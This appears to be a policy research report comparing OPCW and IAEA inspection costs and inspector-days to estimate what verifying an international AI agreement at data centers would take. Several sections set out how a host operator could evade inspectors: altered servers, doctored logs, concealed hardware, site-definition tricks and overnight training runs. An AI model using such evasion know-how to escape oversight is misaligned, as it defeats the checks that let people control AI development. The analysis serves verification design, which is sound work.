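The burden on chemical plants depends heavily on what one counts. The OPCW's budget gives estimated operating costs for industry inspections at each class of site. The estimates include travel and allowances, interpreters, equipment shipping and rented rooms, but not salaries. Dividing them by the planned number of inspections gives the following averages for 2024.

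| Class | Inspector-days per inspection | Operating cost per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 17 | €19,000 |
| Schedule 2 | 22 | €23,800 |
| Schedule 3 | 17 | €22,400 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 10 | €13,000 |
| All four classes | 14 | €16,400 |

The OPCW probably counts inspector-days differently from the definition given earlier, which covers only time at the facility. For visits to chemical weapons sites, it multiplies the number of inspectors by the length of the whole mission. If it does the same for industry, inspectors spend less time at the plant than these figures suggest.

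Including salaries raises the cost per inspection. A revised budget from the OPCW (2024) shows €22.3 million for inspections in 2024 and €10.5 million for a separate verification program. The €22.3 million pays for inspectors, their training and their equipment, and some of it is for inspecting chemical weapons sites. The OPCW planned 2,760 inspector-days at industrial sites and 539 at weapons sites. Splitting the money in that proportion would make industry's share €18.7 million, or about €93,000 per inspection.

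Adding the verification program brings the total to €32.8 million, or €164,000 for each of the 200 inspections. This is an upper figure because it includes all the work on weapons sites as part of the cost of industry inspections, but it excludes the OPCW's general administration, the national escorts and everything the companies spend.

The same inspection costs €16,000, €93,000 or €164,000, depending on which costs are counted. The lowest figure is useful for estimating the cost of one more inspection by an existing inspectorate, while the higher ones are a better starting point for estimating the cost of setting up a new one.

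The OPCW's budgets for 2026 and 2027 also suggest that most of the verification money goes to maintaining a trained staff, whether or not they travel. The OPCW set aside €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and provisionally €34.2 million for 2027, or €158,000 and €142,000 per industry inspection. The 2027 budget adds 31 inspections but only €963,000, or about €31,000 per extra inspection. That figure is rough because the difference between the budgets also reflects other changes, such as inflation.

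The inspections program had 121 professional posts in 2024 for 3,299 planned inspector-days, or about 27 days per post. Fifteen people could cover those days if each spent 220 days a year in the field, but some of the 121 are managers and planners, and inspectors also train, write reports and stay ready to investigate alleged chemical attacks. A new AI inspectorate might not need so large a reserve, but it would certainly need more people than its planned inspector-days alone would require.

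### What firms pay

The British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) gives the number of declarations and inspections but not what they cost companies. For a rough estimate, suppose an inspection in the last and largest class occupies four employees for three days and takes another eight staff-days to prepare for, a total of 20 staff-days. At an assumed €500 a day, the inspection costs the company €10,000, somewhat less than the OPCW's operating cost for the same visit. Inspectors come to such a plant once in 34 years on average, so the yearly cost is about €300.

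Paperwork may well be a larger burden than inspections. The British ministry collects information on chemicals from about 350 organizations a year, while inspectors visited only three industrial sites in 2025. If each organization spends two staff-days a year on its declaration (also an assumption), declarations take 700 staff-days, against 60 for the three inspections. Inspections would be the larger burden only if this comparison were off by more than a factor of ten. Simplifying the forms in an AI agreement might therefore save operators more trouble than shortening the visits.

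Before the convention took effect in Britain, the government consulted the chemical industry intensively. Companies had reason to worry that inspectors might interrupt their work and that rivals might learn how they made their products.

Inspectors made 172 visits to the four classes of site in Britain between 1997 and 2025, about six a year. Britain had five inspections in all in 2025, including those of the Porton Down laboratory and a site that stores and destroys old chemical weapons. The ministry reported that all five ended without incidents or unresolved issues. India had hosted 383 industry inspections by June 2024, and the yearly number rose from one in 1997 to a peak of 27 in 2013.

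This evidence is limited because the British account comes from the office that escorts the inspectors and whose job is to make the visits go smoothly. That office would know if a plant had refused inspectors access, but it might never hear about a stolen trade secret. Companies also accept the inspections partly because they are rare, and a company can put up with a good deal once in three decades. The record supports the claim that companies can bear inspections at this rate, but it is little evidence of how they would respond to monthly ones.

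### Keeping secrets while showing enough

Inspectors may ask only for information that is strictly necessary and relevant to the inspection. OPCW staff can see sensitive business information only if they need it for their work. In Britain, unauthorized disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is usually a crime. According to the British guide, the inspectors' approach is to do their job with the minimum necessary burden on the site.

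A company puts that restraint into practice through managed access. It can remove unrelated papers from an office, cover equipment that has nothing to do with the declared chemicals, log off unrelated computers, or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive room. It can also let inspectors choose records at random, such as one filing cabinet out of twenty, and then black out unrelated secrets in the documents inside. The company reveals only a small part of its records this way, but it has a reason to keep all of them accurate because it doesn't know beforehand which part inspectors will choose.

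Two things discourage companies from abusing managed access by covering everything. The British guide warns them that routine use of managed access will look suspicious and lead to more questions. A company must also show that its activities are lawful, however much it covers. If inspectors see too little to confirm this, they can record an uncertainty, which embarrasses the company's government in front of every other member. The government therefore has its own reason to push the company toward openness, which its escorts can do during the inspection.

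### What changes in a data center

Much of this would carry over to data centers. An operator could brief inspectors, walk them past the server rows and show them purchase records while the computers kept running. The national authority is also worth copying, because it gives each company an escort who knows the treaty and the company's legal rights.

The records check works less well for data centers. A chemical that leaves a tank has to go somewhere, so missing tonnes are a sign that something is wrong. Inspectors could try the same sum with the example site's accelerator-hours, but a finished computation leaves no residue, and the operator writes the logs. The sum would also have to be very precise, because a one percent error, which a chemical inspector might put down to spillage, could hide an entire training run. One percent of the site's yearly computing is 8.76 million accelerator-hours,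 or 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations at the speed assumed earlier, which exceeds the EU's threshold.

A data center is also easier to repurpose than a chemical plant. The convention's nearest equivalent is its last class of plants, whose versatile equipment could in principle make something toxic. The OPCW gives those plants five days' notice and visits 3% of them a year, partly because there are so many. Five days' notice would be far too long for AI, because the operator of the example site could start and finish a training run above the EU threshold before the inspectors arrived. Even with New START's shorter notice, inspectors would need records that the operator cannot secretly change.

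A chemical inspector can learn a lot by looking at pipes and reading invoices without interrupting production. But because AI servers are in constant use, an inspector who had to open them or rerun a job might take computing away from the host.

Managed access is the hardest practice to apply to data centers. In a factory, the secret is often separate from what inspectors need to check, so a company can cover a control screen that shows a proprietary temperature and still let inspectors see that the reactor is making paint. In a data center, the model and its training code may be both the operator's most valuable secret and what inspectors need to check. Logging off the computers, a reasonable step in a chemical plant, would hide all of it. Covers and escorts may be enough when inspectors only need to count chips. To check what the chips are computing, inspectors would probably have to let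 machines examine the secret material, as in the secure facility described earlier.

An AI inspectorate should have an easier job than the OPCW because it would have fewer sites to cover. If all 20.2 million frontier AI chips were in data centers the size of the example site, there would be about 202 sites. The OPCW's 200 inspections a year, which reach one chemical plant in 25, would be almost enough to visit each of them annually. The true number of sites would be higher because many chips are in smaller data centers. Still, an AI inspectorate could probably visit large sites much more often than the OPCW visits most chemical plants, so operators could not count on the long gaps between inspections that keep the burden on chemical firms low.

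## What does the IAEA safeguards budget buy?

The IAEA checks that states are not using civilian nuclear sites to make weapons. It calls this work safeguards, and most states accept it under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they find there, much as OPCW inspectors do with chemicals. However, the IAEA relies far more than the OPCW on equipment left on site between inspections, and its agreements use formulas to cap the inspection time it can demand at each plant. Both practices are worth considering for data centers.

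### Where the money goes

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or 39% of the agency's operating budget.

| What the money pays for | € million in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three divisions that carry out inspections | 68.6 | 40% |
| Instruments, such as cameras and radiation detectors | 25.0 | 15% |
| Computer systems for safeguards | 18.2 | 11% |
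| Analysis of states' declarations, satellite images and other information | 14.4 | 8% |
| Laboratory analysis of samples | 12.6 | 7% |
| Planning, methods and training | 9.5 | 6% |
| Special projects and other verification | 5.1 | 3% |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 11% |

Instruments, computers, information analysis and laboratories together cost about €70 million, slightly more than the divisions that send out inspectors. Travel accounts for 4% of the whole agency's operating budget, while salaries and benefits account for 74%.

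The same document lists verification costs that the regular budget does not cover, including €40.2 million for operations and €11.1 million for equipment in 2026. The IAEA hopes that member states will pay them through voluntary contributions, but actual contributions could fall well short. If donors paid for everything, spending on verification would be €223.7 million that year, about 30% more than the regular operating budget for verification. The IAEA can use voluntary contributions for equipment, software, training and outside experts, but not to pay for inspections directly.

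### Eleven days and €132,000 per facility

In 2023 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days on them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA reported the same rounded numbers of activities and locations for 2024, when it applied safeguards in 190 states.

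The 2023 figures average 2.3 activities and about 11 calendar days per location. Dividing the 2026 verification budget by the 2023 counts gives about €132,000 per location, €57,000 per activity and €12,200 per calendar day. The difference in years should not matter much for a rough average, because the number of locations hardly changed from 2023 to 2024.

The OPCW's 2024 verification spending comes to about €9,900 per planned inspector-day, including visits to chemical weapons sites. The IAEA and the OPCW therefore spend fairly similar amounts per inspector-day in the field, even though their equipment and targets differ.

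Calendar days in the field include travel and rest as well as inspector-days, which the IAEA calls "person-days of inspection". An inspector who flies out on Monday, works at a plant on Tuesday and Wednesday, and flies home on Thursday uses four calendar days but only two inspector-days. In 2021, pandemic quarantine added 2,136 calendar days, over 14% of the year's total, but no inspector-days. The average location therefore probably received fewer than 11 inspector-days in 2023.

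Inspection time also varies widely around these averages. A research laboratory with a few grams of uranium counts as one location, and so does a plant that separates plutonium from tonnes of spent fuel. In a hypothetical split where 20 of the 1,300 locations took 300 days each, those 20 would use 6,000 of the 14,000 days, and the other 1,280 would average just over six days each. The few plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make plutonium fuel have historically needed the most inspection.

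Safeguards at a single plant can cost far more than the average. The J-MOX plant, under construction at Rokkasho in Japan, will make reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. The IAEA expects to need €6.4 million for monitoring equipment and software there between 2026 and 2028, excluding inspectors' time. That would cover an average location, at €132,000 a year, for 48 years.

Averages per state also hide large differences between states. By mid-2025, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had small quantities protocols, which simplify safeguards for states with little or no nuclear material (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). The inspection division responsible for Iran has a budget of €29.3 million, about 50% more than either of the other two inspection divisions.

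The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). Field days for that year may therefore fall while most of the agency's costs stay the same, which would raise the average cost per field day even if inspections elsewhere did not change.

### How much inspection a plant must accept

Most safeguards agreements follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 80 limits how much routine inspection the IAEA can carry out each year and defines an inspector-year as 300 inspector-days.

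| Type of facility | Yearly ceiling on routine inspection |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | One-sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 inspector-days |
| Plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √*E* inspector-days, or 450 inspector-days if that is higher |
| Other plant | 100 inspector-days plus 0.4 × *E* |

*E* is the plant's stock of nuclear material or the amount it handles in a year, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. In this unit, material that is more useful for weapons counts for more. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of uranium enriched to 4% is only 1.6 effective kilograms.

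A plant with a tonne of plutonium, or 1,000 effective kilograms, has a ceiling of 30 × √1,000, or about 949 inspector-days a year. That is about the combined ceiling for 19 reactors, and enough to keep two or three inspectors at the plant every day. A plant with four times as much plutonium has a ceiling only twice as high, at 1,897 inspector-days.

The 450-day floor applies to plants with under 225 effective kilograms, where the square-root formula would give fewer than 450 inspector-days. Inspectors do not have to spend 450 days there, but the floor keeps the formula from restricting them too tightly at a small plant that could still hold enough plutonium for many bombs.

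The ceilings give a plant's operator a limit to plan around, as New START's quota did for missile bases, but they are a poor guide to how much inspection actually happens. The average location received about 11 calendar days in 2023, far below the 50 inspector-days allowed at a single reactor.

### How cameras, seals and wider access reduced visits

If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors do not have to measure its contents again. They also do not have to recheck a room if cameras and radiation detectors show that no nuclear material has left it. In 1998 the IAEA began having some of this equipment send its data straight to headquarters, and by 2022 it had more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states. It estimated that this remote monitoring saved about 277 inspector-days in 2010.

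The other way to reduce visits was to learn more about the state as a whole. In the early 1990s, discoveries in Iraq and North Korea showed that inspectors could check declared plants carefully and still miss secret ones. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which states report more of their nuclear activities and open more places to inspectors. After evaluating a state under the protocol, usually for several years, the IAEA may reach the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

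A state with the broader conclusion can move to Integrated Safeguards, a lighter combination of inspections and other checks. For example, someone who steals spent reactor fuel still needs a secret plant to extract the plutonium, so if the IAEA is confident that no such plant exists, it can check the fuel less often. At power reactors, the interval between checks could grow from three months to a year. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states in 2024, and 71 of them were under Integrated Safeguards. The EU noted that the number of states with the broader conclusion was still 75 in the report for 2025, with 63 more under evaluation.

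Even without inspectors on site, staff at headquarters have to review camera footage, analyze satellite images and keep the data secure. Equipment also wears out, and the IAEA expects to need €93.2 million between 2026 and 2035 to replace critical safeguards equipment and software, including cameras, detectors and laboratory instruments. It says this covers about 52% of its forecast replacement costs, which implies a total of about €179 million, or €18 million a year. The regular budget provides none of the €13.8 million needed for critical replacements in 2026 and 2027.

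Since 2023 the IAEA has also used a more standardized method for deciding what to inspect in each state with the broader conclusion. Analysts map the ways the state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. Routes that are quick or involve sensitive material get more inspection. By mid-2025 the IAEA had developed or updated plans for 45 states this way, and for almost all of them it expected no more field activities than before. The overall effect on field activities was very small, so the main benefit seems to be better targeting.

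### Did Integrated Safeguards really save 176 days per state?

The first systematic attempt to measure these savings was a regression on the IAEA's published figures for 1980 to 2022. It estimated how the total number of inspector-days each year changed with each of several variables while the others stayed fixed. The full model included eight variables: the number of states under Integrated Safeguards, the number of remote data streams, the amount of voluntary spending, the amount of nuclear material, the number of facilities, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, the number of Additional Protocols in force, and the year.

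Each additional state under Integrated Safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer inspector-days a year, a statistically strong result. Voluntary spending had almost no effect. Each additional data stream was associated with about 2.5 more inspector-days, the opposite of what the IAEA intended. Inspectors may have spent the time they saved on other work at the same plants, or the IAEA may have installed more streams where it already had more to inspect.

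A 2004 estimate put the saving from Integrated Safeguards at about 5% of all inspector-days, and about 20% at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. A later estimate for reactors that no longer needed quarterly inspections was several hundred days in total. Multiplying 176 inspector-days by the 69 states under Integrated Safeguards in 2022 gives a much larger saving of about 12,000 a year. That figure is hard to believe, because many of these states have few nuclear facilities and 176 days is more than the whole yearly allowance for three reactors.

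In the regression, each Additional Protocol was associated with an increase in inspector-days about as large as the decrease associated with Integrated Safeguards. A state needs the protocol to qualify for Integrated Safeguards, so the model predicts little net change for a state that adopts both. The extra work under the protocol may be temporary, but the data are yearly world totals, so they can't be used to test this for any one state.

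The analysis also uses many variables but only about 43 yearly observations. Most of the variables rose together over the period, which makes their effects hard to separate. When the outcome was the number of inspections instead of inspector-days, none of the three innovations had a clear effect in the full model. Integrated Safeguards appeared to save roughly ten inspections per state only in a smaller model that left out the variables for nuclear material, facilities and protocols, and that model explained little of the variation.

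The regression therefore supports the view that Integrated Safeguards reduced inspection time, but its figure of 176 days per state is not a sound basis for planning. The estimates of 5% overall and 20% at simpler plants are more plausible, though they are old and came from people working on safeguards.

### Flat budgets and late payments

The amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards keep growing, but the budget does not grow in real terms. In 1985 a group of the largest contributors to the United Nations called for zero real growth, meaning that the IAEA's budget should rise only with prices. The agency has exceeded that limit a few times, for instance after the Chernobyl accident, but it still applied the limit to its 2025 budget update.

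Member states chose zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, which keeps the budget the same in euros even as prices rise. The IAEA had estimated that it needed 3.8% more each year to cover rising costs. If its costs rise at that rate, the verification budget of €171.4 million will buy in 2027 what €159.1 million bought in 2025, a cut of about 7%. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries that also spoke for China, described the 2027 budget as a further 3.8% reduction.

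Some of the money also arrives late. According to the EU, member states still owed €124.2 million in regular contributions, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025. The EU called the increase in unpaid contributions unprecedented and warned of a serious risk that the agency would run short of cash. In May the EU (2026) supported raising the IAEA's reserve for such gaps to one-twelfth of the regular budget. That would be about €37 million, or one month of spending, while the unpaid contributions equaled more than three months.

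Late payments are hard on an inspectorate that spends most of its money on salaries. It cannot quickly dismiss trained inspectors and hire them back when the money arrives, so it may have to postpone equipment purchases or travel. Late contributions to the OPCW, described earlier, caused the same problem. An AI inspectorate would need either a larger reserve or a source of income that did not depend on governments paying on time.

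### What states pay

Member states fund the IAEA's regular budget according to a scale based on the United Nations scale. A country with no reactors therefore helps pay for inspecting countries that have dozens. In 2026, the IAEA expects to recover only about €1.5 million directly under safeguards agreements, less than 1% of its verification budget.

The budget leaves out much of what inspected states and companies spend on safeguards. Each state needs an office to account for its nuclear material and report to the IAEA. Plant staff have to keep records, escort inspectors and sometimes interrupt their work. Fewer inspection days should reduce the escorting, but the Additional Protocol requires more reporting from states. A regime could therefore spare the inspectorate a visit while adding several days of paperwork for a national office.

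An AI agreement could divide the cost differently by charging host countries according to the computing power they operate. The countries that make inspections necessary would then pay a larger share, but a few rich hosts could more easily leave the inspectorate short of money by withholding payment.

### Would a square-root ceiling suit data centers?

A ceiling like the one for plutonium plants would rise more slowly than the size of the data center. The table shows how two ceilings would grow from an arbitrary starting point of 20 inspector-days a year at a site with 10,000 accelerators.

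| Accelerators at the site | Ceiling in proportion to size | Square-root ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 inspector-days | 20 inspector-days |
| 100,000 | 200 inspector-days | 63 inspector-days |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 inspector-days | 200 inspector-days |

Some inspection work grows slowly with the size of the site. Inspectors need one safety briefing whether a site has 10,000 accelerators or a million. A larger building may have more doors and outside cables to check, but probably not a hundred times as many. Operators of large sites would also know that expanding would not bring a proportional increase in visitors.

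Checking the computing itself is harder to fit under the square-root ceiling, because the forbidden amount of computing stays the same as the site grows. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run at the EU's threshold would take about 0.8% of the example site's yearly computing. If inspectors divided the year's computing into equal-sized pieces and checked them at random, they would need about 380 checks for a 95% chance of finding part of the run. At a site ten times as large, the same run would take 0.08% of the computing, and they would need about 3,800 checks. The ceiling would allow just over three times as many inspector-days for ten times as many checks.

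Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. That is 0.8% of the stock at a plant with 1,000 kilograms and 0.2% at a plant with 4,000. The larger plant has four times the plutonium, but its ceiling on inspection time is only twice as high, so inspectors there depend more on continuous monitoring instruments.

The same division of work could suit data centers. A square-root ceiling could limit inspectors' time on site, while the number of automated checks rose in proportion to the site's computing. The agreement would need a separate limit on how much of the host's computing those checks could use. Without machines that both sides trust, the ceiling would probably leave the largest sites with too little inspection, and a forbidden run would be easiest to hide there.

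Integrated Safeguards would be harder to copy for data centers. A reactor operator who diverts spent fuel still needs another plant to make it usable in a bomb, but a data center can complete a forbidden training run on its own. If inspectors were confident that a country had no secret data centers, they might be justified in visiting less often to count chips, since there would be nowhere to install stolen ones. That confidence would be a much weaker reason to check less often what the declared chips were computing.

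The formula would also need a clear definition of a site. Under a square-root ceiling, two separate data centers with 50,000 accelerators each would together be open to 41% more inspection than one with 100,000. An operator could therefore reduce its inspections by declaring two neighboring buildings a single site.

Counting accelerators would cause another problem as chips improved, because a site could double its computing power without adding chips. An AI agreement could instead weight each accelerator by its speed, as the effective kilogram weights uranium by its usefulness for weapons, and update the weights as new chips appeared.

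## How many inspector-days would an AI data center need?

No inspectorate has yet timed its staff inspecting an AI data center, so an estimate has to start from the tasks they would carry out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists the main ones. Inspectors could match chip identifiers to the declared inventory, confirm that the host uses only approved types of chip, look for tampering, and examine activity logs and training records. They could also check that the site stays under any limit on computing power and follows the agreed security rules. The list doesn't include working times or team sizes.

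A later paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafts a treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each country would keep a register for inspectors to check against, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of these chips, and update it at least every 90 days.

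### The work of one visit

The table gives the estimated inspector time for a full visit to the example site, which has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers. All the times are assumptions. Inspectors do most tasks in pairs, so that one can record what the other finds.

| Task | Assumed work | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|
| Safety briefing, tour and closing meeting | Six inspectors for half a day | 3.0 |
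| Counting and identifying servers | 12,500 labels at ten seconds each, in pairs | 8.7 |
| Checking for tampering | 298 servers at five minutes each, in pairs | 6.2 |
| Servicing cameras and network taps | 100 devices at 15 minutes each, in pairs | 6.3 |
| Reviewing records | Two inspectors for two days | 4.0 |
| Following up anomalies | 125 servers at ten minutes each, in pairs | 5.2 |
| Total | | 33.4 |

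Six inspectors would need about five and a half days to inspect an AI data center, or about 33 inspector-days. That is more than twice the OPCW's average of 14 inspector-days for a chemical site, even though the OPCW's figure probably includes travel.

The estimate for anomalies assumes that 1% of the servers do not match the register. A site this large will always have some servers out for repair and others with replaced parts, and a register up to 90 days old will miss some of these changes. If 5% did not match, following them up would take 26 inspector-days, and the whole visit would take 54. An operator could therefore shorten inspections considerably by keeping accurate records.

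Five minutes per server is also optimistic. It might be enough to read serial numbers and look at seals, but inspectors who had to slide out a server, open it and examine the boards might need half an hour. The tampering check alone would then take 37 inspector-days.

The first visit would take longer because inspectors would have to install the cameras and taps. If two inspectors needed an hour to install each device, 100 devices would add 25 inspector-days.

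Time on site is less than half of the work. If each of the six inspectors spends two days traveling, the visit uses another 12 working days. Staff at headquarters then have to review camera footage, compare logs and write the report. Suppose this takes one working day for each inspector-day on site. That is roughly in line with the IAEA, where analysis, computers and instruments cost about as much as the divisions that send out inspectors. The 33 inspector-days on site then become about 79 days of work in total.

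### How many servers should inspectors open?

Two inspectors would need 260 inspector-days to check all 12,500 servers at five minutes each, so they would have to rely on a random sample. Suppose the host has altered 1% of the servers, or 125, to hide forbidden work. By the sampling formula given earlier for traffic records, the chance of finding at least one altered server with 298 random checks is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁸, or about 95%.

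If the host alters fewer servers, inspectors need a larger sample, but the altered servers can do less computing in total. The table shows both effects, assuming as before that each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The sample sizes account for inspectors never opening the same server twice, which lowers the first from 298 to 295.

| Altered servers | Servers to check for a 95% chance | Inspector-days | Time the altered servers need for 10²⁴ operations |
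|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (1%) | 295 | 6 | 29 days |
| 25 (0.2%) | 1,411 | 29 | 145 days |
| 10 (0.08%) | 3,235 | 67 | 1 year |
| 1 | 11,875 | 247 | 10 years |

A single altered server would take a decade to reach the draft treaty's limit, so searching for one would be a poor use of inspectors' time. Ten altered servers would take about a year. A sensible target for a yearly visit is therefore between 10 and 125 altered servers, and the tampering check would take between 6 and 67 inspector-days. Inspectors should still check all of the few machines connected to the monitoring equipment, because a host could falsify the whole site's records by altering one of them.

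The calculation assumes that an inspector who opens an altered server will notice the alteration. If inspectors recognize only half of the altered servers they open, the chance of success with 298 checks falls from 95% to 78%. If they recognize one in ten, it falls to 26%. Some alterations, such as a change to the software built into a chip, may be invisible, and no number of visual checks would find them.

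The host must also have no influence over the sample. An operator could close one aisle for maintenance and put all 125 altered servers there. The inspectors would then check 298 clean servers elsewhere, with no chance of finding an altered one. To prevent this, the inspectors could draw serial numbers at random after they arrive and treat any server the host cannot show them as an anomaly. They would also have to watch the halls until they finish, so that nobody can move a label from one server to another.

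Wasil and colleagues name hidden hardware and doctored logs as the likely ways to deceive inspectors at a data center. Inspectors who sample servers from the register will miss any that the host never registered, so they can find hidden servers only by walking through the building and accounting for its rooms, cables and power.

### Annual visits, surprise visits or residents?

The number of inspector-days per year depends mostly on how often inspectors come and whether they ever leave.

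| Arrangement at the example site | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|
| One scheduled visit | 33 |
| Two short-notice visits under a quota | 67 |
| Two resident inspectors working day shifts | 440 |
| Two inspectors present at all hours | 2,190 |

A scheduled visit is good for counting chips and servicing equipment. It is much less useful for detecting tampering, because an operator who knows the date can restore any altered servers beforehand.

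Short notice takes away that opportunity, but the inspectors still have to come at the right time. With 125 altered servers, a host would need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. If inspectors visited on two random days of the year, the chance of at least one visit falling within those 29 days would be 15%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 37 visits. Even if the inspectors only opened servers, those visits would use about 230 inspector-days a year, and the operator would be inspected every ten days on average.

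The draft treaty also allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, and the host country must give access within 24 hours. These inspections would be fairly short if inspectors only had to check whether a building contains a large cluster, since racks and cooling equipment are easy to recognize from inside. With four inspectors spending two days at each site, 20 inspections would take 160 inspector-days. The treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

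Scher and colleagues propose continuous on-site verification of declared data centers. Their draft leaves the methods to a technical body, which could choose among inspectors, cameras, power measurements, devices on the chips and reruns of declared work. They cite US precedents for constant government monitoring of private companies: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors on site.

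Two resident inspectors would also fit another of the draft's rules. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve in writing any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The example site could perform 10²² operations in just over four minutes, so almost any serious training there would need their approval.

If the two resident inspectors each work 220 days a year, they supply 440 inspector-days, more than 13 times as many as one annual visit. They would spend part of that time on work that visiting inspectors would otherwise have to travel for. The draft would let inspectors watch chips enter or leave a site and would require supervision when an operator destroys broken ones. If one batch of chips moved each week and two inspectors each spent half a day watching it, that work alone would take 52 inspector-days a year.

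Even two residents could not watch a site continuously. If they took turns, they would cover 40% of the hours in a year. If both worked the same day shift, the site would be without inspectors for 16 hours a day. The example site could perform 10²⁴ operations in seven hours, so it could reach the treaty's limit twice overnight. Wasil and colleagues define continuous monitoring more strictly, as having inspectors at a facility at all times. Keeping two people there day and night would take a staff of about ten.

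The nuclear comparison is also imperfect because a resident inspector at a power plant checks safety, and the plant's owner usually wants to avoid an accident too. A resident at an AI data center would have to allow for the possibility that the host was hiding something. Two residents would therefore need cameras and taps to cover the hours when they are away and the computing they cannot see.

### Can inspectors replace technology that is not ready?

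Scher and Thiergart argue that access can stand in for immature technology, and this works well for locating chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the chip security needed for reliable remote monitoring was still two to five years away. But an inspector can read a serial number today, and a camera on the doors can then show whether the chip leaves the building. Governments willing to open their data centers could therefore start before the technology is ready and replace some of the inspectors with it later.

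Physical access can also help limit what the chips compute. Training requires far more communication between chips than inference. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow connections between groups. The slow connections can carry the text a trained model produces, but not the data that training needs to move between groups. Inspectors could confirm this arrangement by looking at cables and network equipment, without seeing any code.

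The example site would have 782 such groups. If two inspectors spent ten minutes on each, checking them all would take 33 inspector-days, which would double the length of a full visit. The site could also no longer train large models efficiently, so the method suits only data centers that the host is willing to reserve for inference.

Ansari objects that visits are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The estimates above support both points. Reliably catching a month of cheating would take 37 surprise visits a year, and keeping two people at one site around the clock would take a rotating staff of ten. He also reports that companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are small by current standards, but if such methods improve, slow cables will be less of a barrier to training.

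Past computing is even harder to check. Wasil and colleagues think visits could probably detect unauthorized training only if the chips kept activity logs, so for this task visits depend on some of the technology they are supposed to replace.

The argument for giving inspectors access is therefore strongest for counting chips, guarding doors and checking cables, which they could do now in what seems a manageable amount of time. They would need automated tools to check the computing itself.

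Remote checks could also help inspectors decide where to look. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared work. Auditors would learn only whether the chip was in use, which inspectors could later compare with the operator's reports. Two inspectors would need less than half a day to visit 20 suspicious servers, but might need weeks to find them without remote checks.

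### What earlier treaties suggest about who inspects

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it held a two-day event at which about 60 professionals, researchers and students used the data to study AI inspections. The sample contains 99 verification mechanisms, or procedures for checking compliance, from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. A single treaty can have several mechanisms.

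Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95%) in two-country agreements, compared with 53% in agreements among more countries. In the rest of the latter, international bodies carried out the inspections, whether created by the treaty (26%) or already existing (21%). These institutions accounted for 21% of all mechanisms in the database but for nine of the 13 that dealt with challenges.

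In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) used the same database and found that institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other. They conclude from this that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as backup.

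The finding fits the inspector-day estimates, since a permanent inspectorate can spread the cost of cameras and data systems over many sites and years. But it is weak evidence that institutions cause more remote monitoring, because the IAEA watches stored nuclear material, which is well suited to cameras and seals, while many two-country treaties covered missiles that moved around.

The numbers are also small, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues give the ratio without the counts behind it. About 21 of the mechanisms used institutional inspectors and 78 did not. If seven of the 21 and three of the 78 used remote monitoring, the ratio would be 8.7, and reclassifying two or three cases would change it substantially. The database counts procedures, not inspector-days, so it cannot show whether remote monitoring reduced the number of people on site. The two analyses also differ on the number of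 agreements, 33 versus 31.

The historical pattern suggests that a first agreement between only the United States and China would probably have each country inspect the other. The draft treaty goes further by having both countries run independent verification efforts alongside the treaty's technical body. If each insisted on repeating a full visit to the example site, the 33 inspector-days would become 67, with no more chips checked.

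Mutual inspection can require many inspectors even at one site. The American monitoring post at Votkinsk had thirty, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If each worked 220 days a year, they would supply 6,600 inspector-days, about as many as one annual visit to each of 200 example sites would take.

### How many inspectors would the world's data centers need?

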